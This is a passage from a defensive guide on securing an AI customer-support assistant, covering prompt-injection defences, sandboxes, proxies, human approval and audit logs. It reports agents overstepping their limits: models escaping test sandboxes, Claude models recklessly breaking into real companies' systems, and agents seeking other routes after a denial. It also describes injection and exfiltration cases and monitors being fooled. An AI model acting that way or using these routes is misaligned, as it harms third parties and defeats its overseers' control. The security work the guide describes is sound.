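2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It opens the ticket and labels the text as untrusted.
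3. The quarantined model reads the ticket and returns an email address. The interpreter stores the address with the same label, and the privileged model never sees it.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a written policy. For example, the policy might allow the email only if the address matches the one on the customer's account.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. If ticket 88 contains an attacker's address, the quarantined model may return it, but the policy stops the email. If the ticket contains an instruction to export all customer records, the instruction has no effect because the program has no export step.

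CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add actions to the plan, but not that the data is true, so the quarantined model might still return a false summary. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which extends the design to agents that operate a computer, also points out that the privileged model cannot plan a task whose steps appear only in the untrusted data, such as "do what this file says".

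Like Progent, CaMeL trusts whoever makes the request. To use it for tickets, the shop itself would have to write the trusted request and treat everything in the ticket as data.

### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the hidden-instruction benchmark that Shi and colleagues used to test Progent. In later tests, CaMeL did block attacks well, but it also prevented a lot of ordinary work.

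*SecureClaw* (2026) reran an adapted version of CaMeL on the full benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, a competing system. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested CaMeL on the banking tasks. It completed 18 of 48 runs with its policy checks on, about half as many as with them off. They attribute the lower completion rate to strict policies that made many tasks impossible. Some attacks succeeded when the checks were off.

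Both comparisons come from developers of rival systems, who may not have set up CaMeL as well as its own developers would. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) have less reason to make CaMeL look bad, since one of them helped develop it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, they tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks. Even with no policies switched on, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

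Most of these failures happened because the privileged model has to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected result can add a step, whereas CaMeL can follow only the branches already in its program. Stronger models seem to write programs that include more of the necessary branches, so the failure rate may continue to fall.

### Successors to CaMeL

Dividing work among several agents can undo CaMeL's protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each using CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details. One agent read the applicant database, which contained a hostile instruction. The coordinating agent did not obey the instruction but pasted the summary into its written request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the details to an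 outside address.

Multi-CaMeL extends CaMeL by giving agents two separate channels. One carries instructions and blocks anything derived from a tool's output. The other carries data, which the receiving agent's planning model cannot read. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection, but the benchmark's attacks do not adapt to the defence.

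The shop's split assistant would have the same weakness if its form included a "notes" field that another model treated as instructions, because the ticket's author could then instruct that model through the notes.

CaMeLoT, a September 2026 extension of CaMeL, checks the privileged model's program before any of it runs. Software maps every path the program could take and tests each one against rules about the order of steps, such as "never pay a refund before checking for an earlier one". If a path breaks a rule, the model receives that path and can repair the plan. CaMeL itself checks each tool call only when the program reaches it, and by then earlier steps may already have changed something. Because CaMeLoT simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans.

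Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's labels. Suppose a program sets a flag to "low" and changes it to "high" only if a secret account balance exceeds $10,000. If the flag stays "low", CaMeL does not label it as secret, although it reveals that the balance is at most $10,000. LLMbda, their programming language for agents, closes such gaps and comes with computer-checked proofs that its labels work. A program can still declare untrusted data acceptable, but it must do so explicitly so that reviewers can find each exception.

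Their agent completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks on, and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file requested, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false request. Labels can show that a payment request came from an untrusted file, but not whether the request is genuine.

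## Isolating code execution and network access

So far, each of the support assistant's tools does one thing. Suppose the shop adds a tool that runs code. A support manager asks which products customers most often report as broken, and the assistant writes a short program that counts those reports for each product in last month's 30,000 tickets.

The policy engine can check a refund because the request contains an order number and an amount. A request to run a program contains only the program, and no software can reliably predict everything a program will do from its text. Once running, the program can do anything its account on the machine permits, such as opening other files or contacting other computers. A component that uses a command line has the same freedom, and one that operates a browser can fill in any form on any page it reaches. The shop therefore has to run the program in a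 sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts access to files, the network and the system.

### Four kinds of sandbox

Programs open files and network connections by making system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles these requests.

A restricted process is an ordinary program, but the host machine's kernel filters its system calls. A container also has its own set of files and view of the machine, but still uses the host's kernel. gVisor, an open-source project, puts a second kernel layer between a container and the host. Firecracker, from AWS, runs a small virtual machine with its own complete kernel.

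| Sandbox | Shared with the host | What an escape needs and reaches | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | The kernel, and any files the rules leave open | One kernel flaw or a gap in the rules; then the user's files or the whole machine | Starts almost at once, but each program needs its own rules |
| Container | The kernel | One kernel flaw or a careless setting; then the host and its other containers | Starts quickly, but programs that expect the whole machine may break |
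| gVisor | A small set of system calls | A flaw in gVisor and another in the host's kernel; then the host | Some kernel features are missing, and some programs run more slowly |
| Firecracker | The processor and a few simulated devices | A flaw in the virtual machine software or the host code behind it; then the host | Starts in about an eighth of a second, but has no graphics or AI accelerators |

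According to gVisor's introduction for security researchers, a program confined only by the host kernel's own restrictions could compromise the host with a single system call. gVisor handles every system call in its own code instead of passing it straight to the host, and makes a limited set of host calls where necessary.

Virtual machines used to start too slowly to create one for every task. *Firecracker* (2021), a blog post about starting a virtual machine for each visitor to a website, reports that ordinary ones took from 20 seconds to a minute to start. AWS reports that a Firecracker virtual machine of the default size starts in under 125 milliseconds on one type of server.

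The table isn't a strict ranking. gVisor's *Security Model* warns against assuming that a virtual machine is safer just because it uses special hardware, since the virtual machine's strength depends on how much of the host's code it exposes. gVisor's developers have an interest in that comparison, but they also acknowledge on the same page that "a sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture".

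Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three of these approaches in use. Code that Claude executes on Anthropic's servers runs in a gVisor container that lasts for one session. Claude Code, which works on a programmer's own computer, uses a restricted process. Claude Cowork uses a virtual machine because it is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge whether a command is safe. The virtual machine had drawbacks besides its start-up time. At first the whole agent ran inside it, so users couldn't use the agent at all if the machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the agent outside and kept only code execution inside. Customers' security software also couldn't monitor what happened inside the machine.

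In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment and had reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Anthropic's products, the widely used sandboxes held, but a network proxy that the company had built itself failed. A small company would do well to rent a maintained gVisor or Firecracker service and spend its own effort on configuring file and network access.

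### Why files and network both need limits

*Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) introduced a sandbox for Claude Code that limits which files a program can read and change and where it can connect over the network. InfoQ (2025) reports that Anthropic believes neither limit works properly without the other.

If the shop limited only file access, the program that counts broken products could still send all 30,000 tickets to a stranger, because it has to read them to do its job. If the shop limited only network access, a program on the manager's laptop could copy a saved password into the finished report, which the manager then emails to a supplier. The program could also alter a start-up file so that other code runs outside the sandbox the next morning.

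In a test by Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to run a prompt in Claude Code that looked like routine instructions but included a request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repetitions. The instruction came from the user, so a filter for instructions from third parties had nothing unusual to detect. Restricting file access could have kept the credentials out of Claude's reach, and restricting network access could have blocked the transfer. Such restrictions also let a company ask its staff for fewer approvals, as the next section discusses.

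### Setting up the sandbox

For the broken-products report, the shop could proceed in this order:

1. Create a new sandbox with an empty, temporary file system, before any software opens the task's files.
2. Add only the folders the task needs: a read-only copy of last month's tickets, without names and addresses, and an empty folder for the result.
3. Leave out every stored secret, including database keys, cloud credentials and signed-in browser sessions.
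4. Refuse all outgoing traffic except through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests only to an approved list of destinations.
5. Have the proxy add any credential that an approved request requires.
6. Set limits on running time, memory and spending from outside the sandbox.
7. Copy out the result, check it, and destroy the sandbox.

The first step must come before the others because just opening a project can run code. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let an attacker's code run before the user had agreed to trust a folder. In one, Claude Code read a settings file in the folder at start-up and ran a command in it.

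Limiting folder access is harder for coding agents, which need compilers and many other programs. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes how the company gives agents in its automated workflows a read-only view of the machine's file system and covers selected parts with empty temporary folders. Claude Cowork lets users choose between read-only access, full access, and access that allows changes but no deletions. Anthropic warns that a shortcut inside a permitted folder can open a forbidden one unless the software finds out where the shortcut leads before checking whether that location is allowed.

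A component that operates a browser should start with a fresh profile and no saved logins, because a signed-in session gives it access to the account even when no password is visible. If it must sign in somewhere, it should use its own account.

For the fourth and fifth steps, GitHub runs the firewall, the connection to tools and the connection to the model in separate containers. The agent's container holds no key for the model, so its requests go through a proxy that adds the key. OpenShell, an open-source program from the chip maker Nvidia, also places each agent in a sandbox. A supervisor, which NVIDIA (2026) describes as completely separate from the agent, checks the agent's outgoing requests.

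A hijacked program can't steal a key that it never receives, but it may still be able to use the key. GitHub's *Security Architecture* cautions that its proxy doesn't distinguish the agent from other code already running in the agent's container. Spending limits are therefore necessary even when the key is safe. If a faulty program called the model every two seconds at five cents a call, it would spend $90 an hour, or $5,670 between 6 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday. A ten-minute limit would stop it at $15. The host also has to limit memory and processor use, because gVisor relies on it for protection against programs that use up a machine's resources.

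GitHub also controls the agent's output. While the agent runs, it can only propose changes. After it finishes, separate software removes secrets, filters the content and enforces limits, such as a maximum of three proposed code changes per run. For the shop's report, a check might accept only a table of product names and counts.

Destroying the sandbox removes anything the program left behind, including hostile text that would load again the next time the agent started, as a false memory note would. As with sessions, the shop should create a separate sandbox for each ticket.

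### A second guard outside the machine

If the software around an agent fails, a separate control can still block the agent's traffic. In September 2026, Nvidia launched its Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines OpenShell with a hardware monitor called Sentry. Nvidia cites the recent escapes from test environments as a reason for building the platform (NVIDIA, 2026). Sentry runs on a separate processor that handles network traffic. In one of Nvidia's system designs, this processor sits on the agent's only path to its model, so it can cut the agent off without relying on the agent's own machine.

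Nvidia says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds. Sentry needs supported hardware, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), so it suits large data centres better than a shop. The shop can get some of the same benefit from its cloud provider's network firewall, which still blocks traffic if a program escapes onto the host, as long as the host lacks permission to change the firewall's rules.

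### Approved sites that accept uploads

An approved list usually contains site names, but one site can offer many functions. Claude Cowork's list included Anthropic's own service, which the product needs. Outside researchers showed that a malicious file in a user's folder could make Claude upload other files to that service using the attacker's key. The proxy let the files through to the attacker's account because the destination was on the list.

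Anthropic concluded that every function available at an approved site is a possible way out of the sandbox. Its new proxy rejects any request that does not carry the credential issued to that sandbox. Anthropic put this check inside the virtual machine because its servers could not distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's.

The shop has the same problem if it approves a file-sharing site, a code-hosting service or a public package registry, where programmers download and publish software. It could copy the packages it needs to an internal server and leave the public registry off the list. If a program must use an outside service, the proxy can allow only certain kinds of request. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports that an OpenShell policy can let an agent read from a service but not write to it.

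Nvidia tested this in twelve sessions, totaling about nine hours, in which agents tried to get write access to a protected code repository. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent changed the repository. The evidence is modest because the test was short and Nvidia chose the attacks, but the one error shows why a fixed check should follow an AI reviewer.

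Blocking writes doesn't stop every leak, because a request to read a page can carry data in its address, as the image links in the previous section did. The proxy should therefore allow only specific addresses where possible.

### Separate accounts for development, test and production

Developers write software in a development environment, try it out in a test environment and run it for customers in production. These environments should have separate cloud accounts, with separate keys and no network connection from development or test to production. Separate folders or databases within one account give much less protection, because a key that covers the account covers them all. The token that the PocketOS agent found covered a whole account, so it could not have deleted the live database if that database had been in a different account. The coding platform Replit later separated its customers'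 development and production databases for a similar reason, after an incident described in a later section.

In the test account, the shop's assistant can refund invented orders through a payment key that moves no money. The customer records should also be invented, because a copy of the 200,000 real ones would expose those customers if it leaked, and staff tend to guard test systems less carefully than live ones.

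Separation helped limit the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. Anthropic ran its cybersecurity tests on dedicated infrastructure without access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. This protected only Anthropic, because nothing blocked access to other parties' systems.

### Anthropic's test incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The company disclosed a fourth incident in September. In each test, the model had to find a piece of secret information in a fictional company's network. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the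 tests.

| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one, and reached a database of live records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed |
| Internal research model | It broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped after recognising that the system was real |

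The models did not have to break out of anything. Each of the seven runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and no one stopped them. The earliest incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions either.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had apparently believed the simulation story. It withdrew that claim in September, after examining the models' reasoning more closely and finding that they had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and had pursued the task recklessly. Mythos 5, the worst case, usually carried on until the evidence was unambiguous, even when researchers edited its transcript to make the real internet more obvious.

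Anthropic still believes that isolating the environments as intended would have prevented all of the incidents. That seems right, because a blocked connection stops a model whether it is deceived or reckless. Other safeguards were less dependable. The company later tried monitors that review a model's reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

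The false sentence in the prompt may have made matters worse by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as simulated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now tells testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the first instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured. The document also acknowledges that Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration, and had no process for verifying it.

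### Testing the boundary from inside

A configuration file shows what an engineer intended. To find out what the sandbox actually blocks, the engineer has to run a test program inside it, under the same account and settings as the agent:

| Attempt from inside the sandbox | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Open an approved page | It works |
| Contact an unapproved site, by name and by numeric address | The connection fails |
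| Connect to the live order database and the payment software | The connection fails |
| Upload a harmless file to an approved service with a different account's key | The proxy refuses |
| Read a harmless marker file outside the permitted folders | The program can't find it |
| Search the files and settings for keys | There are none |
| Run beyond the time limit | The host stops the program |

The first attempt guards against a misleading pass. If the network is down, every forbidden connection fails, even if the sandbox wouldn't block it. The engineer should also test with IPv6, the newer form of internet address, if the machine supports it, because a firewall may have rules for only one form.

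Anthropic now wants its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. The shop can automate this by having the harness create the sandbox, run the test program and start the agent only if every result is correct. It should repeat the test whenever someone changes the approved list, the proxy, the sandbox's software or the cloud network. NVIDIA's OpenShell fixes file and process limits when the sandbox is created but allows new network rules while it is running, so a test at the start doesn't cover rules added later. If an outside firm manages the sandbox, the shop should still run the test itself, because Anthropic and its partner each had the chance to check and neither discovered the open connection.

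Even companies with large security teams find gaps in their network restrictions. While closing such gaps in September 2026, OpenAI paused training, testing and other work in which its most capable models use tools, according to Digital Trends' *Nvidia has a fix for rogue AI agents*.

The test program tries only the routes its author thought of, so it would probably not have found the previously unknown flaw that OpenAI's models used. For evaluations with reduced safeguards, Anthropic asks partners to first have the model itself look for a way out of the sandbox, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. That is reasonable for a laboratory testing a model's hacking skills, but a shop that uses its sandbox only to count broken lamps would benefit more from promptly installing its sandbox provider's security updates.

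## Choosing which actions need a person's approval

Access limits and sandboxes restrict what the support assistant can do, but some permitted actions still need judgement. A $180 refund on a customer's own order might be fair, or it might reward a false complaint. The shop has to decide which actions should wait for an employee's approval. If it chooses too many, employees run out of time and start approving requests without reading them.

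### Four levels

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise that designers or operators, and never the agent, decide when an action needs approval. Otherwise a hijacked assistant could rate its own $400 refund as harmless. The shop can base the levels on the impact and reversibility in its inventory, and enforce them through the policy engine that sends calls to review:

| Level | When it applies | In the shop |
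|---|---|---|
| Run | Low impact and easy to undo | Look up the signed-in customer's order |
| Run and report | Low impact but hard to undo, or moderate impact and easy to undo | Refund up to $50; send a template email to the address on the account |
| Wait for approval | High impact, or moderate impact and hard to undo | Refund between $50 and $500; send a freely written email |
| Never allow | The task doesn't require it, or one mistaken approval would do too much damage | Refund above $500; export customer records; change the assistant's own permissions |

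If the team can't agree on a level, it should start with the stricter one. High model confidence shouldn't lower the level. Rittenhouse and Johnson send high-impact actions to a person regardless of the confidence score, according to Help Net Security.

"Run and report" works only if someone reads the report in time. With a one-day delay on refunds, an employee can check the list each morning and cancel the bad ones. The "never allow" level protects the shop from reviewers' mistakes. A tired employee who might approve a bad $450 refund can't also approve an export of 200,000 records, because that request never reaches her.

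### The staffing sum

Suppose 5% of the shop's 1,000 daily tickets need a two-minute review. Those 50 reviews would take 100 minutes a day and cost $50 at $30 an hour. Reviewing every ticket would cost $1,000 a day and take more than 33 hours, which is more than four employees could cover in eight-hour shifts.

The refund threshold greatly affects this workload. Suppose 100 customers a day ask for refunds. Of these, 40 want $20 or less, 70 want $50 or less, 90 want $100 or less, and all 100 want $500 or less. The shop still allows at most 100 refunds a day without an employee's approval.

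| Largest refund without approval | Refunds to review each day | Review time | Most the shop can lose in a day without a reviewer's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100 | 200 minutes | $0 |
| $20 | 60 | 120 minutes | $2,000 |
| $50 | 30 | 60 minutes | $5,000 |
| $100 | 10 | 20 minutes | $10,000 |
| $500 | 0 | 0 minutes | $50,000 |

At the $50 threshold, the 50 daily reviews cover 30 refunds and 20 other requests, such as unusual emails. Lowering the threshold to $20 would cost another $30 a day and reduce the maximum loss by $3,000. Assuming reviewers caught every bad refund, the change would pay for itself if the worst case happened more than once in 100 days.

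The review queue needs a limit too. A faulty assistant that proposed 60 large refunds a minute for half an hour would create 1,800 requests, or 60 hours of work at two minutes per review. The gateway should stop adding requests and alert someone long before the queue reaches that size.

### Whether a person can always be involved

MeriTalk (2026) reports that two US officials disagreed over how closely people need to supervise AI tools at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Agriculture Department, questioned whether agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He would have the tools do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

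The staffing calculation supports Rojas's position when there are many actions and each one is minor. Some Claude Code users already work in a similar way. Anthropic found that experienced users let it act without asking about twice as often as new users did, but also interrupted it more often.

Phogat's position is stronger for actions that nobody can undo. Phogat also stressed keeping personal and law enforcement data inside agency networks, and reporting a leak afterward can't undo it. An agency could follow Rojas for routine work and still require approval before an agent sends a sensitive file outside the network. Requiring approval for every step would take a lot of staff time, and evidence on how people review requests suggests it might not be very safe.

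### What the reviewer needs to see

Many approval requests give people too little information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

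For the $180 refund on order 640, the screen could show:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact action and target | Refund $180 to the card that paid for order 640 |
| Evidence | The customer's message and photo, the delivery date, and no earlier refunds |
| What changes | The shop pays $180, leaving $40 of the order that it could still refund |
| Whether the shop can undo it | Yes, until 9 a.m. tomorrow |

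These facts, like the refund policy, should come from the shop's own systems, not from the model. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also recommends showing whether the user can recover from an action.

Sometimes an action is dangerous because of earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the tool and the recipient are both permitted.

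In one test, 80 unpaid volunteers each used one of four approval screens, with 20 people per screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
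| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, so the shop still needs its fixed limits.

### Binding approval to the exact action

Suppose an employee approves the $180 refund, and the harness tells the model to go ahead. If the model then writes a new tool call, it could ask for $480 or name a different order. Hossain and colleagues recommend tying each approval to the details that the person reviewed and checking again if they change. The shop could do this in four steps:

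1. The gateway saves the complete request, including the order, amount and recipient.
2. The employee approves that saved request in the staff system. A ticket that claims "your manager has already approved this" has no effect.
3. The gateway checks the policy again, in case someone has refunded the order in the meantime.
4. The gateway sends the saved request to the payment software unchanged, and marks the approval as used.

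For an email, the saved request must include the full text and any attachments. For a program, it must include a copy of the code, because the code can change after someone approves it.

### When nobody answers

If nobody answers an approval request, the action shouldn't happen. The Five Eyes guidance recommends that agents stop and escalate by default in uncertain situations. In the shop, a request could move to a second employee after two hours and expire after a day, after which an employee would handle the ticket by hand. The customer should receive a message that someone is looking at her case.

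The assistant also shouldn't try to get the same result another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for alternatives after a person denies a request. The gateway should therefore also block store credit for an order while its refund is awaiting approval or after an employee has refused it.

For reversible actions, the shop could treat a lack of response as approval. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel the action, with the option to undo it afterwards. This would suit changing an order before dispatch, but not sending an email.

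### How well people review requests

People who see many approval requests tend to pay less attention to each one, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026, although the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

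An experiment in the same report gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since most testers missed the danger even when they were fresh. They may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects.

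In Yan's study, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which, such as reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve or reject every action blocked only 59.6% of those seven. In a second group, a model sent all seven to the participants for a decision, and they still approved 46.1%. Automatically picking out the right requests therefore doesn't ensure that people will reject them.

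A third group wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. This group blocked less than the group that was asked to approve every action, yet felt just as much in control. A company that sets most actions to "ask" still has to decide on most of them later, as each request comes in.

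People stopped 13.6% of bad requests in Anthropic's experiment, 45% with the plainest screen in Hossain's, and 59.6% in Yan's first group. The tasks differed, and so did how often requests were bad. Half of Hossain's requests and seven of Yan's 18 were bad, compared with one prompt in each of Anthropic's sessions. Bad requests should be rare in the shop too, so Anthropic's figure may be the best guide.

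Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens when attention runs out. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a fixed capacity, then becomes less reliable:

**reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity), but never below 0.2**

With a reviewer capacity of 25, 57% of dangerous actions got through when every action went to review, compared with 42% when only the riskiest 64% did. An attacker could also tire the reviewer with harmless requests. When the system sent most routine actions to review, 50 such requests gave a hidden malicious one a 40% chance of approval. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, so only the general pattern is useful. On the same assumptions, one employee doing all 50 of the shop's daily reviews would be catching only half of the bad requests by the end of the day, while two employees doing 25 each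 would stay within capacity.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue. The shop can also measure how many bad requests its reviewers catch by adding a few fake ones to the queue each week, with the payment disabled. If reviewers approve many of them, the shop should lower the limits instead of relying on review. Speed targets for reviewers would make the problem worse.

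### Automatic reviewers

One way to keep reviewers attentive is to send them fewer approval requests. A sandbox helps because an agent doesn't need permission for actions that can't affect anything outside the sandbox. Anthropic reported an 84% drop in permission prompts when its own staff used Claude Code with a sandbox.

Another way is to have a second model review the actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic gives this reviewer the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results, because either could lead it to approve something it shouldn't. A quick check flags anything suspicious, and a slower one examines what was flagged. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or stops if no user is available.

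In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their approval would have helped very little. Auto mode did less well on 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions, missing 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode's reviewer identified the danger but treated a vague instruction or an earlier approval as consent. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions.

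These are a vendor's results for its own product, and they compare auto mode with typical users, not careful experts. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The shop could have an automatic reviewer check actions that would otherwise run unchecked, such as refunds of up to $50, and send doubtful ones to an employee. If it wrongly stopped 0.4% of 1,000 harmless calls a day, employees would have four more reviews. Claude Code's reviewer, like Progent and CaMeL, treats whoever makes the request as trusted, so the shop's reviewer would need different instructions.

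## Recording what the component did

Reviewers approve some bad requests, and the refund policy allows small refunds without review. When the shop discovers an undeserved refund, it needs a log (a record that software writes as events happen) to find the cause and check whether the same thing happened elsewhere.

### What an investigator needs to find out

The log should contain enough to answer five questions:

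1. What happened?
2. Under whose authority?
3. What had the model read?
4. What changed?
5. What else did the same cause affect?

Microsoft advises companies to be able to quickly establish what happened, what authority it happened under and what changed. An agent's log also has to record what the model read, because a sentence in a document can cause an action, and the model may have read that sentence hundreds of times.

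Microsoft also describes investigations that stall even though logs exist. The logs record which tool ran, but the company deploying the agent never settled whether the agent was using its own identity or the user's, so nobody can tell who authorised the action.

Many companies may overestimate what they can reconstruct. In the Illumio survey of 1,100 decision-makers, 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes, Help Net Security reports. Both figures are self-reported, so the true shares could be lower. A team can check its own records by picking one of last month's refunds at random and trying to answer the five questions about it.

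### A complete record of one refund

Suppose a customer writes that her $40 lamp flickers, and the assistant refunds it. The full record could look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Run and step | Run 7f3a, step 4 |
| Time | 14 October 2026, 10:32:07 UTC |
| Component | Support assistant, under its own identity |
| User | Customer 118, signed in, ticket 61120 |
| Permission used | Refund order 512 up to $40; expires at 10:37 |
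| Versions | Model of 15 September; system prompt 31; refund policy 14 |
| Material the model had read | Ticket 61120; order 512; help article 315, version 3 |
| Tool and arguments | Refund: order 512, $40 |
| Policy decision | Pay: ticket open, customer's own order, total $40, 37 refunds today |
| Approver | None needed up to $50 |
| State before | $40 paid, $0 refunded |
| Result | Accepted, reference R-20931; $40 refunded |

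For the $180 refund on order 640, the approver field would contain the employee's name and the exact request she approved. Recording the earlier state helps staff reverse a change.

No single program has all this information. The harness records the versions and what the model read, the gateway records the policy decision, and the payment software records the result. Each attaches the run number to its records so that an investigator can match them. Microsoft calls such numbers correlation IDs.

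The gateway should write its log entry before it forwards the refund, and add the result afterwards. If the payment software crashes halfway, staff will find an entry with no result and know to check whether the money went out. If the gateway can't write to the log, it should hold the refund.

Refused calls belong in the log too, because they may be the only trace of a failed attack. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend prioritizing cases where a guardrail triggered or a reviewer refused an action.

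### Tracing every refund caused by one malicious ticket

The refund policy limits each ticket to its author's own orders, but a ticket's text can still affect other customers' refunds. Suppose that on 23 September someone writes in ticket 40118 that the shop refunds flickering lamps in full without a photo. An employee believes this and copies it into help article 315. For the next three weeks, the assistant retrieves the article and issues a refund whenever a customer mentions a flickering lamp. The policy allows every refund because each is under $50 and on the customer's own order.

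An employee eventually notices that the customer with order 512 never sent a photo. The investigation could go like this:

1. The investigator opens the record above. The policy worked as written, but the model had read version 3 of article 315.
2. The article's edit history shows that version 3 added the sentence about photos, and that the employee took it from ticket 40118.
3. She searches the log for every run in which the model read that version. There are 140, and 90 of them ended in a refund.
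4. She looks for other copies of the ticket's text, such as memory notes and saved replies, and repeats the search for each.
5. She uses the run numbers to find the 90 payments and see which have not gone out yet.
6. Employees read the 90 tickets, because some of the lamps really were faulty.

The last step takes three hours at two minutes per ticket. If the log didn't include what the model had read, employees would have to check all 2,100 refunds from those three weeks (100 a day), which would take 70 hours.

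A match shows only that the model had read the article before it proposed the refund. The shop can estimate how many refunds the article caused by rerunning some of the tickets in its test environment with and without the article. Each ticket should be run several times both ways because the model's output varies.

### Why the model's own account is not a log

An AI assistant might email a customer that it refunded $40 after checking her photo. A language model generated that sentence, and the photo may not exist. Microsoft warns that if a company logs only the model's responses, its audit trail "looks present but is useless for forensics" because it lacks the tool calls, permissions and decisions of other systems.

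Asking the assistant about it the next day doesn't help much either. The model has no memory of the earlier run in a new session, so it will produce a plausible explanation from whatever text the harness supplies.

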